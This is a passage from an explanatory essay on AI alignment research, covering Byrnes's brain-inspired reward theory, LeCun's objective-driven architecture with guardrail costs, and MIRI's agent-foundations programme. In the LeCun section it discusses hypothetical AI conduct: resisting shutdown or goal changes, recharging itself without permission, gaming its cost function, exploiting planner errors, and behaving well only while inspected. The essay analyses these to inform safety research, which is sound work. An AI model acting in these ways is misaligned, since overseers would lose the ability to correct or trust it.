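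Byrnes's examples of sociopaths are a couple of acquaintances and an anecdote. These are too few to show how sociopaths behave in general, but one good counterexample is enough to show that something is unnecessary. The main weakness is that these people do have social instincts. Byrnes grants that sociopaths find it more interesting to manipulate people than toys, and he suspects that they have the usual circuits with some of them set very low. So his examples show that a person can reason well with very little sympathy, but not that anyone could become intelligent with no social drives at all. An interest in other people might be what gets a child to learn language.

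He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions, but these cases add less. Autistic people may have different social instincts from other people, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to others. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so SM's injury doesn't show what happens when a drive is missing from the steering subsystem.

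Still, he hardly needs the stronger conclusion, because a machine with a keen interest in people and almost no sympathy for them would be dangerous enough.

### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed. If Byrnes is right, the unpleasant signal comes from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist. That concept is somewhere in the learned world model, and genes could not have specified where. The designer of the warehouse robot had the same difficulty finding the shelves in an unlabelled model.

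Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with thought assessors, which Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, explains in an essay for Asterisk magazine. A thought assessor is a circuit in the learning subsystem that takes input from many neurons in the world model and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall, and others predict goosebumps or crying.

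Byrnes's best-developed example is laughter, which many biologists think evolved to signal play. A young animal that is wrestling with a friend needs to show that it isn't really attacking. He believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to expect serious trouble, as when someone tickles a baby. Researchers have found such circuits in experiments on tickled rats.

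The laughter assessor starts out with no idea which situations are funny. It receives signals x₁, x₂ and so on from neurons in the world model, gives each a weight w, and adds them up to get a prediction p:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The innate circuit then either triggers laughter (s = 1) or doesn't (s = 0). One simple rule for learning from this would be to change each weight by

½ · (s − p) · x

Suppose that in a game of peekaboo only one neuron is active, with x = 1, and its weight starts at zero. The weight is 0.5 after the baby's first laugh, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, so the assessor now predicts laughter almost as soon as the game begins. A neuron that is active just as often when nobody laughs as when somebody does would end up with a lower weight. The brain may well use a more complicated rule, but any rule that strengthens helpful inputs and weakens unhelpful ones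 would have the same effect.

The steering subsystem can then use the assessor's prediction as an input. As the child grows, the world model comes to represent subtler mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward silence or a rude joke from a friend. If these activate some of the same neurons as peekaboo, the old circuit can produce a laugh in a situation that no gene could have specified. The laugh also provides a new training signal, which helps the learning subsystem classify the situation as friendly.

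*Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's starter pack for other researchers, explains why the prediction has to feed back into the reward. Genes can build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one that has crawled under the sofa. If only the visible spider produced a negative reward, closing your eyes would make you feel better, and your brain would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. An assessor that responds to the thought of a spider can make the hidden one unpleasant too. In the same way, someone can feel bad about a friend's suffering when the friend is far away.

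If the theory is right, the brain partly solves the problem of setting goals in a learned model whose contents are unlabelled. A designer could perhaps use the same method without understanding the whole model, but would still have to choose the innate signals and arrange the early experiences from which the assessors learn.

### Hawkins and the map on the table

Jeff Hawkins, whose writing helped lead Byrnes to the idea of two subsystems, thinks this division is a reason not to worry about AI. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". In Byrnes's paraphrase, a cortex alone is as harmless as a map on a table. Hawkins attributes greed and the urge to survive to the older parts of the brain, and he is trying to reverse-engineer only the cortex.

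Byrnes agrees that the map is harmless but says nobody plans to build only the map, because people want machines that do things. Hawkins also expects future AGIs to have some equivalent of the older brain. Their safety will depend on how people design that part, and Byrnes says Hawkins gives this little attention. Byrnes also points out a contradiction. Elsewhere in the book, Hawkins describes "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, as trapped in a body with a brutish old brain that could ruin the better future we imagine, but a model without goals could not prefer one future to another.

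A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a better defence of Hawkins. Perhaps engineers *should* build only the map, something like a cortex on its own, and direct it with written instructions instead of a steering subsystem. Whether this could work depends on whether a system that has only learned to predict can be useful without picking up goals from its training data or from whatever its makers do to get it to follow instructions.

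Hawkins and Byrnes disagree more about what people will build than about how the brain works. Both think somebody could learn exactly how the cortex produces intelligence and still not know how to give it a good goal. This supports the idea that knowing how to design intelligence isn't enough to align it. Unlike AIXI, the cortex is a physical thing that somebody might copy.

### Marblestone's case for studying the brain's training signals

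Modern AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored what signals should drive the learning. He thinks neuroscience can help. DQN, the program that learned Atari games, already borrowed from work on how the brain replays memories and learns from dopamine. Somebody still has to decide what a system should learn to want, even if simple learning methods with more data and computing power beat anything copied from biology, as many AI researchers had come to believe by around 2020.

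Animals can't learn only from whether they survive and reproduce, because death comes too late to learn from. Marblestone writes that brains instead supply many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding, and that each species has its own set. He proposed in 2016 that the brain trains different parts of the cortex with many specific cost functions. If we knew which of these cost functions lead people to want to help each other, we might be able to design rewards that do the same for a machine.

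He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, and identifying which innate signals an animal needs before it can develop a concept such as friendliness. This might add some concrete detail to a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that mammals' maternal instinct makes him more hopeful about alignment, since it lets a helpless baby control a much more capable mother. Marblestone estimates that the work would take some very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

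If Byrnes is right that intelligence doesn't require social drives, researchers could study those drives without doing much to speed up AI. But they couldn't study them entirely separately from how the brain learns, because explaining how sympathy becomes attached to a learned concept requires knowing something about how the brain learns concepts.

### How good the evidence is

Some of the best support for the division comes from counting brain cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review recent atlases of the whole mouse brain that distinguish thousands of cell types. Deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. The cortex mostly repeats the same types with small variations. Chen and Macosko interpret this as the difference between a general-purpose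 learner, which can grow by adding copies of the same units, and a collection of innate circuits that each need specialized cell types. This difference would also help explain how the human line could double the size of its cortex in about six million years.

We would expect this if Byrnes were right, but we might expect it anyway. The brainstem controls breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to move with precise timing. A region with hundreds of such jobs would need many types of cell even if it had nothing to do with kindness. The review also isn't independent support, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

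More direct evidence comes from stimulating particular cells. In rodents, this can cause thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Chen and Macosko also cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem affects complex emotions as well as bodily needs. They don't show that the emotions originate there, since stimulating one part of a network can activate the rest.

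Songbirds provide the best evidence that a brain can compute rewards from what it has learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone explains in Asterisk that the young bird's dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This fits the idea that brains have many assessors. But matching a tune is much simpler than caring about a stranger, and neither finding shows that human sympathy works this way.

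Marblestone acknowledges that the details of thought assessors are far from validated and that nobody has fully worked out the biology or the algorithms. He adds that if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, the theory will have little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes agrees that language models differ from brain-like systems. He attributes most of what language models can do to imitating human text, which he thinks makes them easier to align but limits how far they can go beyond human knowledge. In *My AGI Safety Research* (2025) he expects them to level off and brain-like systems to overtake them, though he admits that they haven't levelled off yet. Doubts about that forecast are a reason to give his theory less weight as a guide to AI, even if it is right about the brain.

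A complete theory of the brain might not help with superintelligence either, because innate drives can fail badly when circumstances change. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate has changed, the caribou's arrival has stopped matching the growth of those plants. People have a similar problem with sugar. A machine with human-like drives and far more than human power would face even less familiar circumstances.

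### Reward function design as a field of research

In *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He finds the same imbalance in the parts of neuroscience closest to AI. He also criticizes proposals from leading researchers, including Yann LeCun's plan to build drives into a "cost module", but gives the researchers credit for trying.

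Some research on reward design already exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted, so that the system can judge when to trust the written one. Other work suggests that current practice is poor. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically adjust their rewards by ad hoc trial and error. *The Reward Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion to Byrnes and urges researchers to stop designing rewards by hand. But someone would still have to design the process that produces the rewards, and that process could be wrong in much the same ways.

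Byrnes thinks the usual approach will fail. For example, a programmer who wants an honest AI might give it a negative reward for lying, but the AI receives this reward only when someone catches it, so the programmer is punishing it for getting caught. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, and he expects such rewards to produce systems that behave well until they can safely stop. A possible alternative is to use thought assessors, which let a reward depend partly on what the system is thinking.

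Getting the reward right would still leave the generalization problem. In the starter pack, Byrnes uses the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would produce plenty of reward, but taking it conflicts with goals they have already learned. Some addicts even take medicine that blocks the reward. We approve of this in people, but a programmer who had carefully chosen an AI's reward function wouldn't want the AI to avoid or edit it.

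Byrnes's most detailed attempt at an answer is *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-Like Social Drives* (July 2026). It builds on two drives that he thinks explain much of human decency. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire thinks well of us. People can get a little approval reward just by imagining how they look to others, and Byrnes thinks pride in being honest or helpful comes from this habit. He would leave out of an AI the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

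Neither drive would be safe alone in a very powerful machine. Sympathy alone could lead the machine to strap everyone to a table and keep them blissful on heroin. A drive for approval alone might lead it to flatter people or brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that a mixture would be better, since pride in respecting other people's wishes should discourage the machine from drugging them. He reasons that sympathy has no effect if it is weak enough and overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough, so some strength in between should work. He half admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The range where sympathy does some good might overlap with the range where it does terrible harm, and he doesn't know what the right strength is.

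He also worries that the machine might care about the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. And human honesty may depend on a slight fear of getting caught, which a superintelligence would have no reason to feel. When he examined his own honesty, he first found an image of being caught and ashamed. On reflection he decided that pride mattered more, because he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Introspection by one unusually scrupulous man is weak evidence of how a machine would behave, but it does suggest a mechanism to look for.

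Designers must also decide whether the assessors should keep learning from the innate signals. If they do, the machine will eventually find situations where those signals no longer match what its designers meant. If they stop, the world model will keep changing until what the assessors learned no longer means the same thing. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but tentatively leans towards letting the assessors keep learning, since people already live with that risk.

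Byrnes's current favourite plan is an AGI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it, whether or not they like it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse. To improve on it, he wants to study why people with the same basic drives turn out so differently. For example, some are scrupulously honest, while others tell people whatever they want to hear. He suspects much of the difference comes from how strongly their genes set each drive. A programmer would need to know those settings as well as the general design, and he plans to look for them in research on human personality.

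## LeCun's architecture: safety objectives inside the planner

Byrnes is still looking for innate drives that would make a brain-like machine care about people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a fairly similar machine and is much more confident that people could control it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture, he asks for systems that are "controllable & safe" and writes that this should be achieved "By design, not by fine-tuning." If he is right, knowing how to build the machine would give people much of the knowledge they need to align it.

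Fine-tuning takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it, mostly by example, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. LeCun's objection, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is a version of the generalization problem: people can ask infinitely many questions, so trainers cover the common ones and the model may respond to the rest with nonsense.

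The Harvard slides also contain a mathematical argument that a language model's answers are less likely to be correct the longer they are. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and a model that checks its work sometimes can. The slides also list maths, planning and using tools as weaknesses of language models, but that list is now badly out of date. LeCun now grants that they are becoming really good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, though he still doesn't expect them to reach human-level intelligence.

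LeCun's complaint about the safety of language models doesn't depend on that forecast. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, has argued that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model than an agent with goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun's answer that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants machines that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety constraints.

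LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company, to build them. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had a product or a research result of its own. In February 2026, Becher's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (2026) quoted AMI's chief executive as expecting to need about a year to produce anything usable. In April 2026, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

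### The modules

The design comes from the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). LeCun writes that almost all of its ideas are old and that he is proposing a way to combine them. Suppose a household robot has to clear the dinner table, a job he often uses to show how far robots lag behind ten-year-olds.

The perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the current state of the room, including plates, six sharp knives, and a toddler on the floor. The world model then predicts how an action would change that state. LeCun's method for training it, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has the system learn an abstract description of the scene and make its predictions in those terms instead of predicting every pixel. The description leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact glint on each plate.

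The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun thinks of as discomfort. Part of this number is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write in advance and the robot can't alter by learning. It might be high when the battery is low or a motor is overloading. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints." The intrinsic cost does roughly the job Byrnes gives the brain's steering subsystem. The rest comes from the critic, a trainable network that looks at a state and predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow. It learns from a short-term memory of earlier states and what they led to. Without the critic, the robot would have to run the world model a long way ahead to find out whether a plan ends badly.

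Written out, the cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where each IC is a fixed cost, each TC is a learned one, and the u's and v's say how much each counts. A further module, the configurator, adjusts these weights to suit the task. Finally, the actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost.

### Clearing the table

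In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) separated the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the robot is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are permanent terms meant to ensure safety. The planner applies the guardrails to every state it predicts along the way. If T is the task cost and G the guardrail cost, the actor looks for the actions that make this sum as small as possible:

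F = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the states that the world model predicts, ending with sₙ.

Say the task cost is 1 for each minute the job takes and 1 for each item still on the table at the end. One guardrail adds 50 for every predicted state in which the robot holds a knife within a metre of a person. The toddler is sitting between the table and the dishwasher, and the actor compares three plans:

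| Plan | Minutes | Items left | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the knives straight past the toddler | 2 | 0 | 100 | 102 |
| Carry them round the other side of the table | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the six knives on the table | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The robot takes the long way round. It carries out only the first action or two of the plan, then looks at the room again and makes a new plan, so it can respond if the toddler starts crawling. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used versions of it for decades. LeCun's addition is that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

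This guardrail is a finite penalty, so a large enough reduction elsewhere in the total can outweigh it. If the engineers had set the penalty at 1 instead of 50, the direct route would total 4 and the robot would carry the knives past the toddler. LeCun says the machine must obey its guardrails, so they would have to be absolute constraints or have enormous, permanent weights. Otherwise the configurator could leave the knife rule as written but reduce its weight to almost zero.

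The planner must also handle uncertainty. Suppose the toddler is asleep on the sofa, with a 2% chance of waking up and getting in the way. The direct route has an average cost of 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4, so a robot that plans for the average case will take it. LeCun's slides also allow for planning for the worst case, where the robot counts the full 102 and goes round. But the toddler might also wake up and crawl into the path of the detour. A worst-case planner that includes this possibility will leave the knives where they are, and one that includes enough unlikely accidents may never clear the table at all.

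### What the design would offer

If all this worked, the robot would check every plan against the same constraints before acting on it. Engineers could read the knife rule, test it in thousands of simulated kitchens, and change one metre to two without retraining the whole robot. They can't do this with an ordinary language model, where fine-tuning changes millions of numbers and none is labelled as the knife rule. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, conclude from theory that filters outside a language model can't make it safe. That is a reason to put the judgement inside the system, as LeCun does, but it isn't evidence that his version would work.

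Byrnes agrees that the layout helps. In the comments under his critique of LeCun, he says it matters that engineers know which part of the machine is the world model and which is the critic, even if each part is a trillion numbers they can't interpret. The design gives them this modest mechanistic understanding without extra work.

The check doesn't cover everything the robot does. Planning is slow, and the 2022 design has only one world model, so the robot can plan only one complicated task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode for familiar tasks. The robot plans a task repeatedly, and a separate network learns to produce similar actions directly from what the robot perceives. After that, LeCun writes, the fast mode uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose an action. A robot that learned to clear tables in a childless house might later carry knives near children without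 checking whether that is safe. Engineers could make it run the full check every time, but then it would lose the speed of the fast mode.

### Who writes the costs

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes grants that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI. But he objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's few suggestions would probably produce a machine that tries to escape human control.

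He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, all of which LeCun mentions as possible costs. If a robot is designed to avoid an empty battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or to recharge itself without permission. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, though perhaps not curiosity, but leaving out all three wouldn't be enough. A machine whose only goal is to design a better solar cell would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would keep it from designing the cell.

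LeCun also suggests costs that might make the robot find praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes points out that the paper describes these in only a few sentence fragments, so he has to guess how they would be implemented. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" Engineers train a network to predict the scores, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

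This network would give a nearly perfect score to the heroin scenario that Byrnes later used to argue against a pure sympathy drive. The robot could also get good scores without any people. It might learn that films of happy people lower its cost, start making its own, and find that certain odd textures score far better than any real person's happiness. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from turning off the film.

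The example is a bit silly, but researchers have known for years that small, strange changes to an image can fool a trained network. Here the robot itself searches for such changes, because it is built to lower its cost. LeCun's architecture therefore still has the specification problem. The knife rule looked easy only because "within a metre of a person" is easy to state, and few of the things people care about in a household assistant are as easy to state.

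### Fixed costs and a world model that keeps learning

A commenter told Byrnes that the intrinsic cost takes its input from the machine's abstract description of the world, not from raw video as he had said. Byrnes replied that this might make the intrinsic cost harder to game but would also make it harder to train. If the machine sees someone who is physically comfortable but very upset, its description may emphasize either the comfort or the distress, and the people assigning the scores would need interpretability tools to tell which.

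He also asked about the problem of a world model that keeps changing while the cost stays fixed. Thought assessors have the same problem once they stop learning. For example, in January engineers might attach the knife rule to a pattern of activity in the world model that means "person near a blade". If the robot keeps learning, by June that pattern might mean "shiny object near a wall", and the unchanged rule would no longer protect anyone.

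Another commenter suggested slowing the world model down so that its concepts hardly change in any five-year period. People could then keep up with it, and fixed rules would still match its concepts. This might work for a dishwasher, but LeCun's main complaint about present AI is that it learns too slowly, and a machine that can't form important new concepts for five years seems unlikely to fix that. Engineers could instead reattach the rules after each round of learning. That seems more practical, but they would have to find "person near a blade" among unlabelled numbers every time.

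### Plans that exploit mistakes

The critic can be wrong too. It estimates future costs from situations the machine remembers, and Byrnes expects a capable machine to consider plans unlike anything in its memory, such as using a technology it has just invented. If the critic wrongly assigns a very low cost to one bizarre plan, the planner is likely to find that plan, because it searches for plans with low estimated costs.

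The world model creates the same difficulty for guardrails, since they apply to the states it predicts, not to what actually happens. LeCun's paper acknowledges that predictions may be inaccurate because of limited data or computing power. Suppose the robot considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 would hurt someone, and its world model predicts the harm in 99.9% of those. The guardrail rejects 999 harmful plans and misses one. If the robot picked at random from the remaining plans, it would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of picking the harmful one. But the robot picks the plan that scores best on its objectives, and that could easily be the harmful one, because dangerous plans often score well by skipping precautions.

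An obvious remedy is to penalize plans that take the robot into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks this has promise but doesn't know how to make it work, because the simple versions would also stop the machine from learning and inventing things. That might be acceptable for a machine that only clears tables.

### Laws and aircraft engines

In *Yann LeCun*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun acknowledges that a machine given an objective without constraints such as a ban on killing people may do terrible things without being evil. He proposes adding such constraints and continuing to improve them, much as societies pass and amend laws. He also argues that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate. Byrnes could accept that, since the robot in his battery example has a single goal, which is to stay charged.

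LeCun's favourite comparison for AI safety is aviation. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks guardrails will make AI safe by construction and that careful engineering and regulation can handle the risk, as they did for aeroplanes. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as plane crashes have, but doesn't expect them to wipe out humanity. He has said that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, and he sees little point in debating how to make a design safe until somebody has a halfway credible one.

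This last argument implies that alignment needs design knowledge and has to wait for it. Byrnes's critique is evidence that some of the work can start earlier, since he identified several ways the machine could go wrong from only a sketch, with no code or working model. LeCun's argument is stronger when applied to solutions, because nobody can write the knife rule until they know what kind of description the world model will produce.

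Byrnes also thinks researchers should work out the machine's motives before they finish the other modules. He compares leaving the motives until last to breeding a new intelligent species and treating whether it will care about people as a detail to settle later.

Whether gradual refinement is good enough depends largely on how systems fail. Engineers can take a broken jet engine apart, and it runs the same whether or not they are watching. A capable planner might predict the inspection and behave well until it is over. Laws work partly because no lawbreaker is much more powerful than everyone else combined. But clumsy household robots will break a lot of plates long before any machine can outwit its inspectors, and LeCun is surely right that engineers will learn from this. The disagreement is about whether the faults that show up in weak machines are the ones that matter in strong ones.

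### What the experiments have tested

The clearest demonstration of planning with one of these world models is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video so that it could predict the effects of actions. They used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up objects and placed them as shown in a picture of the goal, although the model had no training data from those laboratories and no reward for the task.

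That is good evidence that a machine can learn to predict mostly by watching and then use its predictions to plan. But a picture of the goal supplies only the task objective. A photograph of a clear table doesn't show whether the plates are in the dishwasher or the bin, or whom the robot should avoid on the way.

Later results also concern performance. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI published VL-JEPA, which works with images and text. LeMagIT reports that it matched somewhat larger models at understanding images with nearly three times fewer decoding operations. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported his training method but found that current models "stay brittle". AMI may also have unpublished results, as the title of ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*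 (2026) suggests.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the guardrails in one of these planners, though a simple one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could stand a wine glass between the robot arm and its target, add a penalty for touching the glass, and count how often the arm knocks it over. Then they could replace the glass with objects that were rare in the world model's training data, and check whether the penalty still works after the model has trained for another month.

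## Programmes to understand intelligence before building it

LeCun expects people to build the machine first and make it safer as they go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers came up with reflective AIXI, spent most of two decades on the opposite plan. Its researchers wanted to understand reasoning machines well enough on paper that whoever built the first very capable one would know how to give it a goal. Johannes Mayer, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has a related plan to write the algorithms of intelligence by hand instead of letting training produce them.

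### Problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

In MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say that a designer has to know both exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. The second has to wait until there is a system to look at, but they argue that researchers can start on the first straight away.

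Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machines, but in a calculation each step follows necessarily from the one before, and no move in chess does. Poe was right about the Turk, which had a person hidden inside, and wrong about machines. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. It scores the endings as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and then works backwards:

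V(position) = the largest value of −V(next position), over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. *Unbounded analysis* points out that the calculation does end, since a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. Nearly half a century passed before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. Still, someone like Poe, who had no idea of a tree of moves, could hardly have started to write a practical chess program.

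MIRI turned this into a method for choosing problems. The blog post *MIRI's Approach* describes a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms) as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would do this, even with that much computing power.

If the goal were to get a high score from an unbreakable box, a program like AIXI would work. But to make diamond, the machine has to identify the carbon in its prediction of the future, much as the warehouse robot's designer had to identify the shelves. It also has to keep the same goal after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. These problems would remain even with a Jupiter-sized computer, so they aren't caused by a shortage of computing power.

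Brute force can be a poor guide to practical methods, though. A computer with unlimited power could sort a pack of cards by trying all 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A practical method works completely differently and needs about 250 comparisons. But even brute force needs a way to check whether the pack is in order, and nobody can write the equivalent check for diamond. MIRI's thought experiment therefore seems more useful for finding gaps in our knowledge of how to specify goals than for finding the first step towards a practical machine.

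Soares and Fallenstein want this understanding in advance because tests can miss things. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested their designs on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would not have learned that this could happen.

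Soares and Fallenstein think people might well build a superintelligent system from parts they poorly understand, but probably couldn't align it. They also think a reliable design would leave open the problem of which goal to give the system. So in their view, knowing how to design intelligence is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. They admit that their results might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but they expect the results to help more with aligned ones.

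### The search for new foundations

In 2017 MIRI began a more practical project alongside this theory. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes it as a search for new low-level foundations for optimization. Modern AI mostly relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method as widely useful as gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. Its staff wrote small software systems to test their ideas. Soares warned that the algorithms would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon, and said that MIRI was not aiming to outperform neural networks.

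The aim was what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was muddled about infinity. (If 8 plus infinity is infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides?) By twenty, he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought researchers were still muddled in this way about "optimization" and about "aiming" a system at a task. He also thought that nobody needs good versions of these ideas to reach AGI, since evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding. Researchers could easily find a way to train AGI before they understood these ideas.

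MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because Soares couldn't tell whether a theory of alignment would speed up AI in general. He gave an example of each possibility.

Interval arithmetic is an example of a theory that is harmless to publish. It calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1 is between 1.97 and 2.03. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If a theory of alignment turned out to be like that, MIRI should share it with everyone. Probability theory is a more worrying example. It can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and publishing a theory of that sort might bring AGI closer.

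Secrecy also appealed to researchers who said they had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed not to share anything. Soares expected the drawbacks to be less criticism from outsiders and more difficulty attracting staff and donors.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that they were progressing too slowly for the time they thought was left before AGI. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI's public research on the theory of agents continued.

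This is some evidence that the understanding doesn't come quickly, even to people who have thought about the problem for years. It is poor evidence that people can't find alignable foundations for AI, because it comes from one small organization that tried for about three years. MIRI's total spending in 2020 was roughly $7.4 million, which included moving its staff during the pandemic. Outsiders can't say much more, because MIRI kept the technical details private. Anyone who tries something similar may therefore have to rediscover any flaw in the theory.

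In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the older theoretical work a clear success whose ideas became foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

By 2024, MIRI's objective had become persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI (2025) describes a "small amount" of remaining in-house alignment research and projects a budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that by then included most of its governance work. In 2026 the governance team published six papers for a single workshop (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026), and MIRI's *Research* page lists a halt to increasingly general AI as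 its current focus.

The change looks more like a judgement about time than a change of mind about understanding. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves open the possibility that a group with much better understanding could build superintelligence safely.

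### Mayer's plan to write the algorithms by hand

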